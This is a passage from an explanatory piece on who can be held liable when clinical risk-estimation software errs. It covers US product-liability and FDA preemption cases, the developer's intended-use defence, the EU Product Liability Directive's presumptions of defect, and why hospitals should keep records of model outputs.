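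Suing the developer is harder in the United States, partly because courts disagree about whether software is a "product", but it is possible. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and the plaintiffs alleged that the design of Cerner's ordering software had delayed the oxygen monitoring her doctor wanted. A federal appeals court let the design claim proceed. Those plaintiffs could point to a feature of the ordering screen, whereas someone harmed by Curiosity's estimate would have to identify a defect in a model with a billion or more parameters.

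A device's regulatory route also affects whether its developer can be sued under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval, which is reserved for the riskiest devices, blocks many state-law claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims about a device that the FDA had cleared only because it was similar to an older one. Exempt software has had no FDA review, so its developer has no approval that could block such claims.

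After an error, the developer can also argue in court that the doctor used the product in a way the developer never intended. To qualify for the exemption, the developer must intend that clinicians review the basis of each recommendation and do not rely primarily on the software. The doctor can reply that the list of factors on the screen gave no real means of checking the number. If courts accept the developer's argument too readily, clinicians will be liable for faults they could not have detected.

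The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link if the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

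The directive doesn't require an explanation of the output, but it makes the lack of one a problem for the manufacturer as well as for the patient. It applies only to claims about products, so national law still governs whether the doctor or hospital was negligent. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made negligence involving AI easier to prove.

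In any of these disputes, the parties will need to know what the software displayed at the time. Running the model again may give a different risk estimate, so a hospital should store the output, the model's version and the record as the model received it. Its contract with the vendor should give it the right to that information.
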